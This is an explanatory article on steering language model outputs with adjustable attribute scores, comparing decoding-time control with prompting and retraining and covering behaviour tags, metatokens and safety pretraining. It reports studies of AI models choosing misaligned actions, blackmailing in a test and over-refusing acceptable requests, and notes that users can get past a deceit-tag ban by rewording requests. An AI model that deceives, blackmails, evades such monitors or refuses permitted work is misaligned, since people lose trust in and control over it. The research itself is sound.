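# Controlling language model outputs with adjustable attribute scores, compared with prompting and retraining

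## How an attribute score changes the next word

Attribute control changes what a language model writes by using a learned score for an attribute, meaning a property of text such as how helpful, offensive or long-winded it is. For each possible next word, the model estimates how likely the word is, and the score estimates whether it will lead to text with the attribute. A single number sets how much the score counts, and whoever runs the model can change that number between answers or partway through one. The two more common ways to change a model's behaviour are to give it better instructions and to retrain it.

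### Writing one token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English most tokens are whole words, but in other languages they tend to be smaller. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a 12-word German sentence. Given the text so far, the model computes a next-token probability for every token in its vocabulary, which is the probability that the token comes next. In the textbook's running example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

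A language model's earlier layers turn the text into a long list of numbers, the model's internal state. The last layer, called the output head, turns that state into one raw score per token (a logit). A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each and dividing each result by the total. A model can have more than one output head, and some systems for attribute control add a second one that scores every candidate token.

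The next step, called decoding, is to pick a token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, which makes the text generic and repetitive, so most systems instead draw a token at random in proportion to its probability. They usually divide the logits by a number called the temperature first. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and makes unlikely tokens even less likely. The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again. Once "all" has been added, "the" has a probability of 0.77. This process repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end.

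The same probabilities give a rough gauge of fluency, called perplexity. For a text of *n* tokens it is

perplexity = P(text)^(−1/*n*)

so a model that gave every token of a text a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4 on it. Lower means less surprising. The figure depends on how a model cuts text into tokens, which makes comparisons between models with different tokenizers unreliable. Nor is lower always better. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, compared ways of making GPT-2 Large, a small OpenAI model from 2019, less toxic. The plain model's texts had a perplexity of 25.6, and those of a version retrained on pairs of better and worse answers had 21.6, which looks like an improvement. But the entropy of the retrained model's continuations, a measure of how varied they are, had fallen from 52.1 to 39.5. Weng and colleagues took the low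 perplexity as a sign of repetition.

### Where to intervene

Prompting changes the text from which the model predicts the next token. Whatever a developer or user writes at the start shifts the probability of every later token. The model's weights, the numbers learned in training, don't change, and the effect ends with the conversation.

Retraining changes the model's weights. Jurafsky and Martin describe four stages of training that most current models have already gone through: predicting web text, practicing how to follow instructions, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. A developer who wants less offensive output can add more training of any of these kinds, and the change applies to every conversation until someone trains the model again.

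The third place to intervene is decoding, between the output head and the choice of token. Temperature already adjusts the probabilities here, but it sharpens or flattens them without regard to what the tokens mean. An attribute score changes them selectively. The division into three places is not perfectly clean, since someone has to train the scorer and there are other places to intervene. *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, a 2026 paper on undisclosed steering, also lists methods that edit the model's internal state while it runs.

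### The formula

Suppose the text so far is "Sam from accounts is a real", and the operator wants the finished message to be inoffensive. The operator needs the probability of each next token given both the text so far and the fact that the finished message will be inoffensive. The model's probabilities are based only on the text so far, but the operator can use Bayes' rule to add the condition that the message will be inoffensive.

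Consider the probability that a certain token comes next and that the finished text has the attribute. There are two ways to write it:

P(token | text so far) × P(attribute | text so far, token)

P(attribute | text so far) × P(token | text so far, attribute)

Both expressions are the same quantity, so one can set them equal and divide by P(attribute | text so far):

P(token | text so far, attribute) = P(token | text so far) × P(attribute | text so far, token) / P(attribute | text so far)

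The candidate token does not appear in the denominator, which is therefore the same for all candidates. It can go, provided the results are rescaled at the end so that they add up to 1:

P(token | text so far, attribute) ∝ P(token | text so far) × P(attribute | text so far, token)

The language model already computes the first factor, and the second is the attribute score. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) builds a system directly on this product, using a small separate classifier for the second factor.

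This example has only three candidates for the next word, and the model gives "idiot" the highest probability. The last two columns show the new probabilities, first when each original probability is multiplied by the word's score and then when it is multiplied by the score squared.

| Candidate | Model's probability | Score for being inoffensive | Product | New probability | With the score squared |
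|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| colleague | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| friend | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.42 |

The products add up to 0.51, and dividing each by 0.51 gives the new probabilities. This total is the denominator dropped earlier. It is the chance, before the next token is chosen, that the message will end up inoffensive. *Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (Deng, Kung and Peng, 2025) keeps the denominator and writes the score as a ratio. "Idiot" has a score of 0.10 against an average of 0.51, so its probability shrinks to a fifth of what it was. *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation* (2024) concludes that a token's effect depends on how much it changes the chance of the attribute, not on how high that chance is. If all three candidates had the same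 score, whether 0.90 or 0.10, their probabilities would stay the same, so scoring can't help when every available token is equally bad.

### Turning the score up and down

The adjustable part is an exponent on the second factor, the control strength γ:

new probability ∝ P(token | text so far) × P(attribute | text so far, token)^γ

With γ = 1, this is Bayes' rule. With γ = 0, every score becomes 1 and the products are again 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, so the scorer has no effect. The last column of the table uses γ = 2. Programs usually work in logarithms, adding γ times the log of the score to the log of the model's probability.

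The exponent γ acts on the ratio between scores, so it separates words with very different scores much faster than words with similar ones. "Colleague" scores nine times as high as "idiot", so each extra unit of γ multiplies the odds between them by nine, from 0.6 to 1 in the plain model to 5.4 to 1 at γ = 1 and 48.6 to 1 at γ = 2. The ratio between "friend" and "colleague" is only 1.06, so "friend" doesn't take the lead until γ passes 7.5. At γ = 10 it leads by 0.53 to 0.47. By then the probability of "idiot" is negligible, and the extra strength mainly amplifies a gap of 0.05 between the scores of "friend" and "colleague", which could easily be the scorer's error.

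Raising γ also makes the text less fluent, because it shifts the choice towards tokens that are less likely under the original model. Over many draws from this example, the original model's perplexity on the chosen tokens is 2.8 at γ = 0, 3.7 at γ = 1 and 3.9 at γ = 2.

*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020), an early system to use the exponent, reweights GPT-2's next-token probabilities with a smaller model and sets the exponent above 1 to push harder towards the wanted class. Deng and colleagues use 1 by default, but raised it to 2 for the Qwen models they tested, whose next-token probabilities were more lopsided and so harder to shift. Yang and Klein mention the option but don't use it, because any value other than 1 departs from Bayes' rule, and the whole text is then no longer a sample of what the model would have written given the attribute.

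In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) let users turn a phrase in their prompt, such as "funny", into a slider that runs from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.5. Setting it to 0 removes the phrase's influence, and 1 is the default. The slider value has the same role as γ, but the method compares the model's probabilities with and without the phrase instead of using a trained scorer. They stopped at 3 because the measured effect levelled off at about 3.3.

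### Why the score must concern the finished text

The second factor in the formula is the probability that the *finished* text will have the attribute if this token comes next. It does not rate the token itself or the text up to and including it. "Idiot" scores 0.10 rather than zero because the message might continue "when it comes to card games, and the kindest man in the building". "Friend" scores below 1 because the message might continue "to every crook in town".

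Two of Yang and Klein's samples show the benefit of this. In one, the task was to write about space, which meant using words from a fixed list. The system wrote of a "mysterious ship". "Ship" was not on the list, but it led easily to "Earth", which was. In the other, the system had to end a line of verse with a rhyme for "fear" on the tenth syllable. "Clear" was already a reasonable word after seven syllables, but it would have come too soon. The system wrote "pretty" first, which made "clear" the tenth syllable. A score based only on the words already written would not have favoured "ship" or "pretty".

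Computing such a score exactly is infeasible. Weng and colleagues explain that it would require multiplying the probability of every possible continuation under the model by the chance that the complete text has the attribute, then adding up the results. With a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens, there are about 10^43 continuations of just ten tokens, so every practical method estimates the sum instead.

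Ordinary text classifiers are poorly suited to scoring partial texts because they learn to judge complete ones. *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (2025), which uses this kind of scoring to keep a chatbot's language simple, rejects them for this reason. Yang and Klein address the problem by training on every opening fragment of each labelled example and giving each fragment the label of the whole. A formal sentence of 20 tokens yields 20 training fragments, all labelled formal. This still leaves a mismatch, because the formula depends on how *this model* would continue the text, while a scorer trained on human writing learns how people would.

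For many attributes, an unfinished text seems to contain enough information to make the estimate useful. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trained small networks to predict features of an answer from a model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before the answer began. Across several models of 7 or 8 billion weights, the networks did better than chance at predicting the answer's length, the number of reasoning steps, which animal a story would feature, which option the model would choose and whether the answer would be correct. However, the answers came from greedy decoding, so each prompt had only one answer to predict, and sampling can produce different answers to the same prompt. In the two tasks where the paper tracked predictions through the answer, accuracy dropped in the middle, where a steering score also has to work, and recovered towards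 the end. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) reports that the behaviour of longer outputs is harder to estimate.

### Steering, displaying and filtering

An attribute score steers the model only if the program uses it to calculate the next-token probabilities before picking a token. Displaying the score or using it to sort finished answers leaves those probabilities unchanged.

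The predictors in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* display information but do not steer the model. They use the internal state for the prompt to predict whether the model is about to refuse, break a required format or comply with a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round its safety training), and the operator decides how to respond. Sometimes the same signal can be used for both display and steering. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained a simple linear predictor to estimate from a model's internal state how many tokens of the answer remained, and found that pushing the state along the same direction changed the answer's length. Zhang and colleagues' interface has a slider for steering and separate highlighting that shows which words each slider encouraged or discouraged. When they moved a slider, the highlighted tokens became more or less probable as the colour predicted 81.4% of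 the time, against 67.2% for tokens without a highlight. The highlighting is thus informative but far from exact, and an error in it misleads the reader but does not change the text.

Filtering, in which the model writes complete answers and the operator discards those without the attribute, gives the same distribution of answers as the steering formula does at γ = 1 with a perfect score. But filtering takes more attempts as the attribute gets rarer. The operator needs two attempts on average if half of all answers pass, and a thousand if one in a thousand passes. In Yang and Klein's verse experiment, the plain model was given 154 opening lines from Shakespeare and produced no acceptable second line, so a filter would have had nothing to keep. With steering, 44% of the lines met the requirements of metre, rhyme and a finished sentence.

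Steering's advantage over filtering is less clear when acceptable answers are less rare. In *DIRECTOR*, Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022) gave a chatbot toxic comments to reply to and had an independent classifier judge the replies. The plain model's replies passed 60.7% of the time. Filtering, which used a separate scorer to pick the best of several finished candidates, raised that to 74.6%, while steering with a separate scorer in the manner of FUDGE reached only 62.8%. Their own steering model reached 90.3%, but most of its lead over filtering came from training the language model and the scorer together. When Arora and colleagues froze the language model so that training for the score could not alter it, the figure fell to 77.5%.

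## The proposals and what they want the scores to do

A developer can run a scorer beside a language model or teach the model to label text itself. Several proposals for the second approach come from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites about AI safety. Roger Dearnaley proposed tags for behaviours such as deceit, and a program could forbid those tags while the model writes. The forum author porby proposed learned tokens that stand in for long instructions. Abram Demski proposed labels for facts about a text, such as its author and date.

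### Dearnaley's behaviour tags

In November 2023 Dearnaley published *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*. P(doom) is forum slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. He was reacting to an experiment in which small models that saw text labelled good or bad throughout pretraining behaved better than models corrected afterwards. He wanted to extend the method to larger models and subtler behaviour.

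To control deceit, for example, a developer first runs a classifier over the whole training set, sentence by sentence. The classifier puts an opening tag before each passage where the writer or speaker is being deceitful, and a closing tag after it. The developer then pretrains a model on the tagged text. Tags are tokens, so the model learns to predict them like words, and at each point it gives some probability that a deceitful passage is about to start. When the model generates text, the program sets the probability of the opening tag to zero.

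Bayes' rule explains why this should work. Suppose that at the start of a sentence the model gives the deceit tag a probability of 0.20. In the training data every deceitful sentence came after a tag, so the other 0.80 belongs to words that begin honest sentences. Removing the tag and dividing by 0.80 gives the probability of each word given that the sentence is honest. This doesn't change the proportions between those words, so honest and deceitful text are separated entirely in training. How well they are separated depends on how accurate the classifier's labels are and how well the model learned them.

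Dearnaley also wanted milder settings than a ban. Adult content is out of place in an office tool but may be what another user wants, so he would tag it, keep it in the training data and leave the decision to whoever runs the model. The program could then raise or lower the tag's logit. Subtracting 2 from the logit multiplies the tag's odds by about 0.14. A tag probability of 0.20 falls to 0.03, but one that the conversation had pushed to 0.95 falls only to 0.72. This is close to the behavior Dearnaley describes, in which the model seldom starts adult content by itself but produces it when clearly invited to. He would let a fiction writer's model use an anger tag freely but forbid the tag in a customer service bot, even when the customer is rude.

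One reader asked why a developer shouldn't classify the model's output and penalise any deceit in it. Dearnaley would run the classifiers on the output too, but he was wary of training on their verdicts, because the model may learn to deceive in ways the classifier misses. Labelling the training data avoids this problem, because the people who wrote it couldn't adapt to a classifier built years later. This is a good argument about the labelling step, but it doesn't cover the moment of use, when a person may be trying hard to get forbidden text out of the model.

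### His case against relying on prompts

Dearnaley starts from the view that a language model imitates the many kinds of people whose writing it learned from. A prompt makes some of these characters more likely but can't guarantee which one appears. He worries about the Waluigi effect, which forum users named after Nintendo's evil twin of Luigi. A prompt that describes an honest assistant may produce a character who only pretends to be honest, because that is a common plot and liars also claim to be truthful. Anyone who can add text to the prompt can also make unwanted characters more likely, and so can chance events in a long conversation. He expects behaviour learned throughout pretraining to be stronger than behaviour set by a prompt, and a ban to hold for as long as the program enforces it. He calls this an intuition and would still write a prompt as well.

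One clear advantage of a ban is that the program applies it outside the text, so users cannot persuade the model to ignore it. But the model decides whether to predict the tag from text that the user helped to write. A user can therefore get past the ban by wording a request so that the model fails to recognise the answer as deceitful.

### The tag's probability as a warning signal

Dearnaley proposed logging the tag's probability at every token, before the program sets it to zero, as a "warning light". A rising value would show that something, perhaps a jailbreak, was pushing the model towards deceit, even though the ban kept the tag out of the text. For the customer service bot, he suggested flagging or ending any conversation in which the anger tag became likely.

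Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) tested a signal of this kind in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*. They fine-tuned three small open models to predict a special token at any point in a harmful answer, while keeping the models' other predictions unchanged. They then added a harmful request to the end of each of 50 ordinary conversations. The token's probability stayed low in the harmless part and rose sharply with the harmful text, and this pattern did not weaken in conversations of up to about 2,000 tokens. The association between the token and harmful text was less secure against someone with full access to a model's weights, who could ignore the flag anyway.

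The alarm thresholds in that experiment were 0.001 for two of the models and 0.01 for the third, so a reading of 0.005 would trigger an alarm in the first two but not in the third. Operators can use the reading to rank passages by risk within one model, but they would badly underreact if they took it as the literal chance of harm.

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) measured the calibration of a similar signal in *Refusal Tokens*. Their model begins each answer with a token for refusing or a token for responding. The average gap between the predicted and actual refusal rates was 0.27, and a simple rescaling reduced it only to 0.23. The tokens were more reliable, matching the kind of answer that followed in 1,296 of 1,371 answers. Many of the mismatches came from answers that opened with a disclaimer and then helped.

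Readers can usually recognize harm and refusal from the text alone, but they often can't recognize deceit, because the same sentence can be a lie or an honest mistake depending on what its author believed. A classifier that reads only the text will label the lies that a reader can spot, and a model trained on those labels learns nothing directly about the others. So the results for harm don't carry over to controlling deceit, the use Dearnaley cared about most.

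### porby's metatokens

In Dearnaley's scheme the model predicts a tag and the program interferes with the prediction. The special tokens that porby proposed in *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, which porby later called metatokens, go into the input instead, where they work like very short instructions. (A corrigible system is one that lets people correct it or shut it down.)

porby's first argument is for keeping qualities separate. If a developer trains a model on the sum of a score for niceness and a score for correctness, a high total can mean a nice answer full of errors or a correct one that is rude. With one token for each quality, and a number attached to each token, the model has to learn the difference. porby's example sets niceness to 0.9 and correctness to 0.05, and the imagined reply cheerfully explains that dolphins have thumbs inside their flippers and can't swim. When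 a developer finds two qualities entangled, say a confident tone and poor calibration, the remedy is to add another token that separates them.

The second idea is to compress a long prompt into a single token. Suppose a developer has a 30,000-token prompt that makes a model behave well. The developer runs the model with the prompt, collects its answers, and then trains it to give the same answers when a single new token replaces the prompt. The token works as a pointer to behaviour that training has put in the weights, and contains none of the instructions itself. porby thought developers could nest and combine such tokens freely.

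This would save a lot of space and computation, but it wouldn't improve the behaviour, because the training target is whatever the model did with the long prompt, including the times it failed to follow an instruction or was manipulated. Combining tokens is also less certain to work than creating them. A model that has rarely seen text that is both very nice and very wrong must extrapolate to that combination, and porby's argument assumes that the qualities are independent enough for this to work. When asked for references in the comments on Dearnaley's post, porby knew of no test at any notable scale, but thought the method would "definitely work" for anyone willing to pay for the computing.

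### Numerical scores or one-token tags

Another reader of Dearnaley's post, who had tried labelling emotions with numbers in a very small experiment, asked whether behaviours had to be categories and suggested numerical or many-dimensional labels. Dearnaley replied that scores would be fine for monitoring. For control he preferred a tag that is exactly one token, because a program can ban a token by changing one entry in the list of probabilities. With a numerical score, the program would have to wait until the text crossed the permitted level, back up and try again. He thought a developer who needed degrees could use separate tags, such as one for mild anger and one for strong anger, and he couldn't think of a case that needed anything finer.

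Part of this disagreement arises because the number can mean two things. A tag's probability is the chance that an angry passage is about to start, so lowering it makes angry passages rarer but no milder. An intensity score measures how angry the passage is, which is what someone editing the tone of a letter would want to adjust. Dearnaley's logit adjustments can change the probability smoothly but the intensity only in steps. His doubts about scores apply mostly to scores for text already written. A scorer that rates every candidate word before one is chosen, as in FUDGE, can use numbers without backtracking.

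### Demski's labelled variables

Demski wants to know what a model is being asked. The main example in *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)* is a request for news articles from 2030. A chatbot will write them, but the user can't tell whether the text is extrapolated from real news, borrowed from science fiction or just written to please them. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, avoids the last problem, but the user has to type something like a headline and a date. The form of this header and what it leaves out also affect what kind of text the model predicts. A date with no newspaper's name, for instance, might lead it to predict a short story.

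Demski proposes that developers consistently label the training data with author, date, topic and type of publication wherever these are known. Demski calls these labels "handles". A user could then set the type to "news article" and the date to 2030, and the model would condition on those values, in the sense of probability theory. In an earlier version of the idea, the model would infer a list of numbers for each author, which users could adjust or blend even where the author's name was unknown.

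The model needs to train on combinations of labels, because date and type can interact. It could learn how articles from 2030 differ from other texts, and how news differs from other writing, without learning how news from 2030 reads. Demski also proposes checking the results by having the model write a text for a given date and then estimate the date of that text. The two dates should agree in probability. A sceptical commenter pointed out that nobody can work out a date from a weekday and a phase of the moon, but a consistent model wouldn't have to, because it would spread its guess over all the dates that fit.

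There is some evidence that source labels can help steer a model's output. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) compared an ordinary model with one trained on texts labelled by source. The test sampled 4,096 texts from each model, with and without the address of English Wikipedia in front. The address lowered toxicity in both models, but more in the one trained with labels. So an ordinary model can already use such a cue, and consistent labelling strengthens its effect. However, the cue is imprecise, because a Wikipedia label also brings in an encyclopedia's subjects and style.

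Demski claims only that a label makes a model more likely to produce what the user asked for. A label can't supply missing data, and Demski accepts that a model asked for news from 2030 has seen none and could still write science fiction instead.

### Objections

The most basic limit of behaviour tags is that someone must list the behaviours first. Dearnaley acknowledges this, and he expected the method to work for AI at about the human level but fail for systems that could invent new kinds of misconduct. Even a complete list may have overlapping entries. When Jain and colleagues suppressed the refusal token for one category at a time, refusals in that category usually fell and refusals in other categories barely changed. The exception was requests that treat the model as a person, such as asking for its opinions or stock tips. Many of these also fit another category, so the model produced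 that category's token and refused anyway. A ban on deceit could miss some lies in the same way if the model classified them as salesmanship.

Readers raised two further problems. The first was that a model barred from producing bad text couldn't warn anyone about it. Dearnaley answered that the classifier should tag deceit but not reports of deceit, so the model could still say "Alice lied to you". That seems right, but it requires a more discerning classifier. The second was that someone who stole the model's weights could use a criminality tag to turn criminal behaviour on. Dearnaley agreed that releasing such weights openly would be unwise. He suggested first making a copy with the behaviour permanently turned off, though that copy would be bad at writing crime fiction.

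Pretraining is also slow and expensive, so a mistake in the definition of a tag could take months to correct. Dearnaley proposes testing tags by fine-tuning first and using the successful ones in the next full training run. These tests may not predict how well a tag works after pretraining, because *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found that a harmfulness tag gave much less lasting protection when it was introduced only in fine-tuning.

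Demski worries that if most texts with a named author are academic papers, a model may learn to write academic prose whenever a user names an author, whatever that author's own style. Demski suggests having the model estimate missing labels during training, so that their absence carries no information. The same problem could affect behaviour tags. If the classifier has been run on only part of the training data, a passage without a deceit tag may be honest or may simply not have been checked, so banning the tag is a weaker guarantee of honesty than it seems.

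Dearnaley and porby also assume a model that only predicts text and has no aims of its own. Training after pretraining may undermine this assumption, and porby notes that such training left OpenAI's GPT-4 less well calibrated on a standard test. A tag learned in pretraining might survive the later training, but a developer would have to measure the warning signal again afterwards.

### From tags to good examples

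By 2026 shaping behaviour in pretraining had become much more popular, mostly without the tags. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied what the training data said about AI. They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to its developers' intentions. The baseline model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered this to 31%. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the training data, lowered it to 9%.

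The researchers wrote these documents around the same scenarios as the questions, which might have exaggerated the effect. But the rate also fell on questions without matching documents, from 40% to 6%. The difference persisted after later training. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the rate was 9% for the finished models trained with the documents and 34% for those trained without them. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit. These results come from multiple-choice answers, which may not match what a model does when it can act.

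Removing bad text worked even less well in experiments by Maini and colleagues. They measured how often harmful requests succeeded after the model had received unrelated training in mathematics. Pretraining on only the safest texts raised the rate from 38.8% to 43.8%. Adding harmful material rewritten as explanation, along with refusals and moral lessons, lowered it to 20.0%. This partly supports Dearnaley's original view that a model should see bad behaviour and learn what it is.

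Anthropic uses a version of the approach for its Claude models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how a base model was trained further on stories about admirable AIs and on generated documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. This training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail someone. Dearnaley welcomed the news in *Claude is now alignment pretrained*. One reader replied that the model may have learned something that only correlates with good values in the situations tested, and that weak models offer little evidence about powerful ones. A later comment suggested "Alignment Midtrained" as a more accurate name, since the documents come after most of pretraining.

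Starting earlier may still help. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) added first-person reflections on values to about 10% of the pretraining documents, and models that saw them from the start of pretraining did best at following a constitution and at moral dilemmas. These reflections, attached to ordinary documents, are fairly similar to Dearnaley's tags, but they are meant to fix one character permanently, and they give the operator nothing to adjust and no probability to monitor.

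### Block, weight or watch

Anyone who wants an adjustable score has to decide early on whether the program will block the attribute, weigh it against the model's other preferences, or monitor it without changing the text.

Blocking suits behaviour that is never acceptable. It needs no calibration, because the program sets the probability to zero regardless of its original value. Its errors are hard to see, since a model that wrongly associates a harmless subject with the tag will avoid the subject.

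Weighting keeps the behaviour available in contexts that need it, but the results then depend on the size of the model's probabilities and the choice of tags. Jain and colleagues made their model refuse whenever a refusal token's probability passed 0.1. With a single token for all refusals, the model wrongly refused 22.8% of acceptable requests that resembled bad ones, up from 13.3%. When they lowered the threshold for only two categories, each with its own token, refusals in those categories rose by about five and eight percentage points, and wrong refusals rose from 11.6% to 11.9%.

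Monitoring the score does not reduce output quality, and an operator can combine it with a ban, as Dearnaley proposed. But when deceit is rare, most alarms are false. Suppose one answer in a thousand is deceitful, and the score flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 answers, it would flag 90 deceitful ones and 999 honest ones. A program that ended the conversation at each alarm would be wrong eleven times out of twelve. A person or a slower classifier could instead check all 1,089 flagged answers and find most of the real cases.

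## Choosing the attributes and labelling the data

Blocking, weighting and monitoring all need a scorer, which learns the attribute from labelled examples. Someone therefore has to define the attribute, find raters, and choose the scale, the amount of text each label covers, and the cutoff between acceptable and unacceptable.

### What makes an attribute usable

If people disagree about which texts have an attribute, the scorer learns a blend of their opinions that may match nobody's. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa (κ), which discounts the agreement that raters would reach by chance:

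κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, asked three native speakers of African American English, a variety with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak, to rate web texts in it. The raters mostly agreed on whether a text had features of the dialect (κ = 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). They agreed much less on whether a language model should produce such a text (κ = 0.19), and only at about chance level on whether the text reinforced stereotypes (κ = −0.02). All three had a background in linguistics, so they probably disagreed because of their values rather than a lack of expertise.

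The wording of the question also affects the labels. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, asked crowd workers whether tweets were offensive to them, and whether the tweets could be offensive to anyone. Pairs of workers agreed 74% of the time about their own reactions (κ = 0.30) and 76% of the time about other people's (κ = 0.48). The κ values differ more than the percentages because κ corrects for chance agreement. Workers less often said that a tweet offended them personally, so two of them were more likely to agree by chance that it did not. The κ values imply chance agreement of 63% for their own reactions and 54% for other people's.

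Raters also have to be able to judge the attribute from the text. They can mostly do this for offensiveness, because a reader can spot an insult without looking anything up, although it may matter who is speaking to whom. Helpfulness can't be judged from the answer alone. "Take two tablets every four hours" could be good or dangerous advice, depending on the question and the drug. A helpfulness scorer therefore needs the request as well as the answer, and its raters need to know whether the answer is right. In *SteerLM*, a method for requesting attributes at chosen levels, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) doubted that crowd workers could compare answers well, so they used volunteers with a university education and coding experience.

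When raters can't check the facts, a scorer may learn what helpful answers tend to look like. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) cites examples from earlier work on reward models, which are scorers trained on people's choices between two answers. Some respond to an answer's length, and some give lower scores to answers that express uncertainty.

Choices between answers also combine qualities such as correctness and politeness into one number, a problem porby wanted to solve with separate tokens. Dong and colleagues avoided it by using separate ratings for seven attributes, including humour, toxicity and helpfulness. They left out attributes such as the presence of personal information, which they would always want switched off.

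### Human raters or models

Human raters misread instructions, lack the knowledge to judge an answer, or differ in how freely they give full marks. Dong and colleagues dealt with this by training a model on the human ratings and having it relabel the data, so that a single standard applied throughout. This evens out errors that differ from rater to rater, but not mistakes that most raters share, because the model learns those as part of the attribute.

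A developer can also label the data with an existing language model instead of human raters, which is cheaper, but some models label inaccurately. Maini and colleagues tried several on a harm scale from 0 to 5. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, often gave 4 or 5 to texts that both human reviewers and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had rated 0. One article about a student's motorised sunglasses jokingly described the sun as a glowing ball of radiation, and Llama gave it a 4, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. A small Qwen model gave a page of Christmas worksheets a 3, citing "illegal activity". Such mistakes are easy to find if the model is prompted to give a reason with each score.

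### One label, grades or several scores

Yes-or-no labels work directly in the steering formula because a classifier trained on them outputs a probability. Grades contain more information about severity, but the developer has to convert them, for example into the probability that a text would get a 3 or higher. Scoring several qualities separately adds rating work for every text.

Yes-or-no labels also require a decision about borderline cases. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, trained their scorers on online comments that several people had rated, and dropped every comment that between 10% and 50% of the raters had called toxic. This leaves cleaner labels, but the training data then contains few mild or disputed cases, and the scorer will have to score many of those when it steers a model.

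### Tokens, sentences or documents

An offensive remark may take up only one line of a long document. If the whole document is labelled offensive, the label also covers the harmless lines, and the scorer needs many examples to learn which part the label refers to.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured how much finer labels help. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed medical text from the training data, either as whole documents or as individual tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology. In their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing tokens set back medical learning as much as a 7,000-fold cut in compute, compared with about 30-fold for removing documents.

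Labelling tokens by hand would be too slow, so the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into thousands of features, many of which have a recognisable topic. They labelled a token as medical if at least two medical features were unusually active on it, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with any medical activity, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not only the last word. They trained a small classifier on these labels and used it to label the full dataset. The classifier uses the text on both sides of each token, because "virus" could belong to medicine or to computing. Scoring tokens during steering is harder, because only the text so far is available.

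Rathi and Radford also tried coarser labels, labelling whole sentences or documents and copying each label to every token inside, and the token classifiers trained on them were only slightly worse. Yang and Klein similarly gave each fragment of a text the label of the whole text.

These results may not carry over fully to offensiveness, because medicine has its own vocabulary, whereas an insult can be made of ordinary words. Rathi and Radford similarly note that a model trained without toxic text has still seen its words in other contexts. A sentence is probably the smallest unit that a rater can sensibly judge for offensiveness.

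### Where to put the threshold

To turn a score into a yes-or-no decision, a developer has to choose a threshold. Lowering it raises recall, the share of unsafe texts that are flagged, and usually lowers precision, the share of flagged texts that are unsafe. A common compromise is the threshold with the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Rathi and Radford normally used the threshold with the highest F1, but they also tried filters that removed up to half of all tokens. These aggressive filters suppressed medical knowledge well but made the models worse at everything else. With enough compute, a large model could relearn most of the harmless material from the remaining text, so a poor classifier with a low threshold could still be useful.

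The steering formula uses the probability itself, so it doesn't need a threshold during generation. But if the training labels came from grades, the developer has already set a threshold by deciding which grades count as offensive. Raising γ can't undo that decision, and will push the model further from everything labelled offensive.

### The Safety Pretraining pipeline

Maini and colleagues wanted to score a whole pretraining dataset for harm, and were more worried about missing unsafe text than about flagging harmless text. They began with a written scale on which text with nothing inappropriate gets 0, mild profanity gets 1, stereotypes or moderate violence get 3, and hate speech or instructions for illegal acts get 5. The rater gives the highest score that applies and does not add up separate faults.

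This scale covers far more than harm in the usual sense. A text can score 2 for a sarcastic remark, mild financial advice without a disclaimer or a brief mention of religious belief. This would make the scale a poor control, because an operator who wanted fewer insults would also get less talk about money and religion. It may still be acceptable for a cautious filter. The broad definition also helps explain why Llama Guard, an existing safety classifier, caught only 10% of the texts that scored 1 or more.

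The scoring itself had four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini scored a sample of web pages on the scale and gave a short reason for each score. The team held some of these back as a test set.
2. Qwen 2.5 7B, a cheaper model, scored the pretraining data using the same instructions.
3. A much smaller classifier scored the same data. It was an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, with an extra layer to predict the score. The team added toxic posts and comments to its training data and gave unsafe examples extra weight. It read long texts in chunks and kept the highest score of any chunk.
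4. Each text received the higher of the Qwen score and the classifier score.

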